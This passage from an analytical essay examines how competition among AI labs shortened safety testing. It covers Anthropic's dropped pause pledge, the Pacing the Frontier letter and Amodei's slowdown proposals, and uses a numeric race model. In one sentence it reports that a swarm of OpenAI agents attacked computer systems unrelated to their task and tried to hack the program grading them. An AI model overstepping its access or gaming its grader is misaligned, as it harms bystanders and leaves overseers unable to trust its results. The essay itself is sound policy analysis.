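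In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety team had nine days to test the model because executives wanted to launch before Google's conference and draw attention away from it. If that is right, competition for coverage shortened the tests, since customers would have received the same product a week later. The Journal also reported that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, but OpenAI's published assessment rated persuasion a medium risk, which its rules permitted.

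Competitive pressure on safety testing seems to have continued. Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model before release, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. People familiar with the work blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

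Part of that explanation is reasonable, because a lab that has already built its tests can rerun them faster on the next model. But automation helps less with unfamiliar dangers, which people find by probing a model at length. Two of the three reports attribute the pressure to rivals' products. Only the account of Google's conference attributes it to publicity, and that account relies on unnamed sources.

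### Anthropic's pause pledge

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the pause pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026 had covered both developing and releasing models. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, published on 24 February, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to follow some of the industry-wide measures only where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

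Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the decision. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable government hackers. The company cited competition more directly in the press. Firstpost reported that it had told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

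The race model provides a test of this argument. Suppose that e is 0.5, the stronger lab leads by 0.1, and it makes a binding promise to keep its safety at 0.8. The weaker lab then wins with a safety level just below 0.7, so the risk is about 30%, compared with 80% if neither lab promises anything. Even the stronger lab is better off, with an expected value of 0.35 instead of 0.2. If e is 0.9, the promise still lowers the risk, but the stronger lab is worse off for making it.

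This works only if the weaker lab uses its easier victory to be more careful. If it doesn't fear a disaster and keeps its safety at 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on rivals being like this. But by Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its original pledge in 2023, so rivals had once responded to its example.

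Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was acting on a forecast of what its rivals would do. It could base that forecast on their releases and on failed attempts at regulation, and its explanation does not cite stories about who was ahead. Press scrutiny did not reverse the change. The Wall Street Journal attributed it to competitive pressure, which thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called oversimplified but not wrong, and many outsiders accused the company of breaking its word. Dropping a contract clause had been easy for OpenAI, but reversing this change would have required Anthropic to restore a promise that might one day stop its business.

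### Proposals to slow everyone down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter eventually signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's control. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

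Some headlines went further than the letter. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) was closer to the letter's text. The difference matters because a legislator could support research into how to verify an agreement without supporting a slowdown now.

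Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and progress had become drastically faster. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments help companies coordinate on pace, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

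These reasons came from what labs could see in their own work and from a rival's accident, which counts against the idea that press rankings prompted the proposal. Other motives are possible. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the New York Times, noted that an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days earlier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan.

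*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Under the plan, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A rule that binds every lab works better in the race model than a promise by one lab. Suppose the law sets a minimum safety level of 0.6, with e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1. The weaker lab can no longer beat a rival whose safety is 0.7 by cutting its own, so the stronger lab wins at that level and the risk falls from 80% to 30%. The stronger lab's expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the weaker lab's rises from 0.1 to 0.35. Amodei could therefore be sincere about the danger, and Karpf could also be right that a leading company would benefit from the rules.

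Amodei also argued that a successful and careful company can lead others to improve their practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. He added that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a reputation for safety attracts staff, as a reputation for leading might, and coverage of labs' safety practices would strengthen both that reputation and the pressure on rivals.

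However, he acknowledged that although the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he is right, a story that Anthropic leads could encourage other labs both to copy its safety practices and to hurry. Nobody has measured which response is larger.
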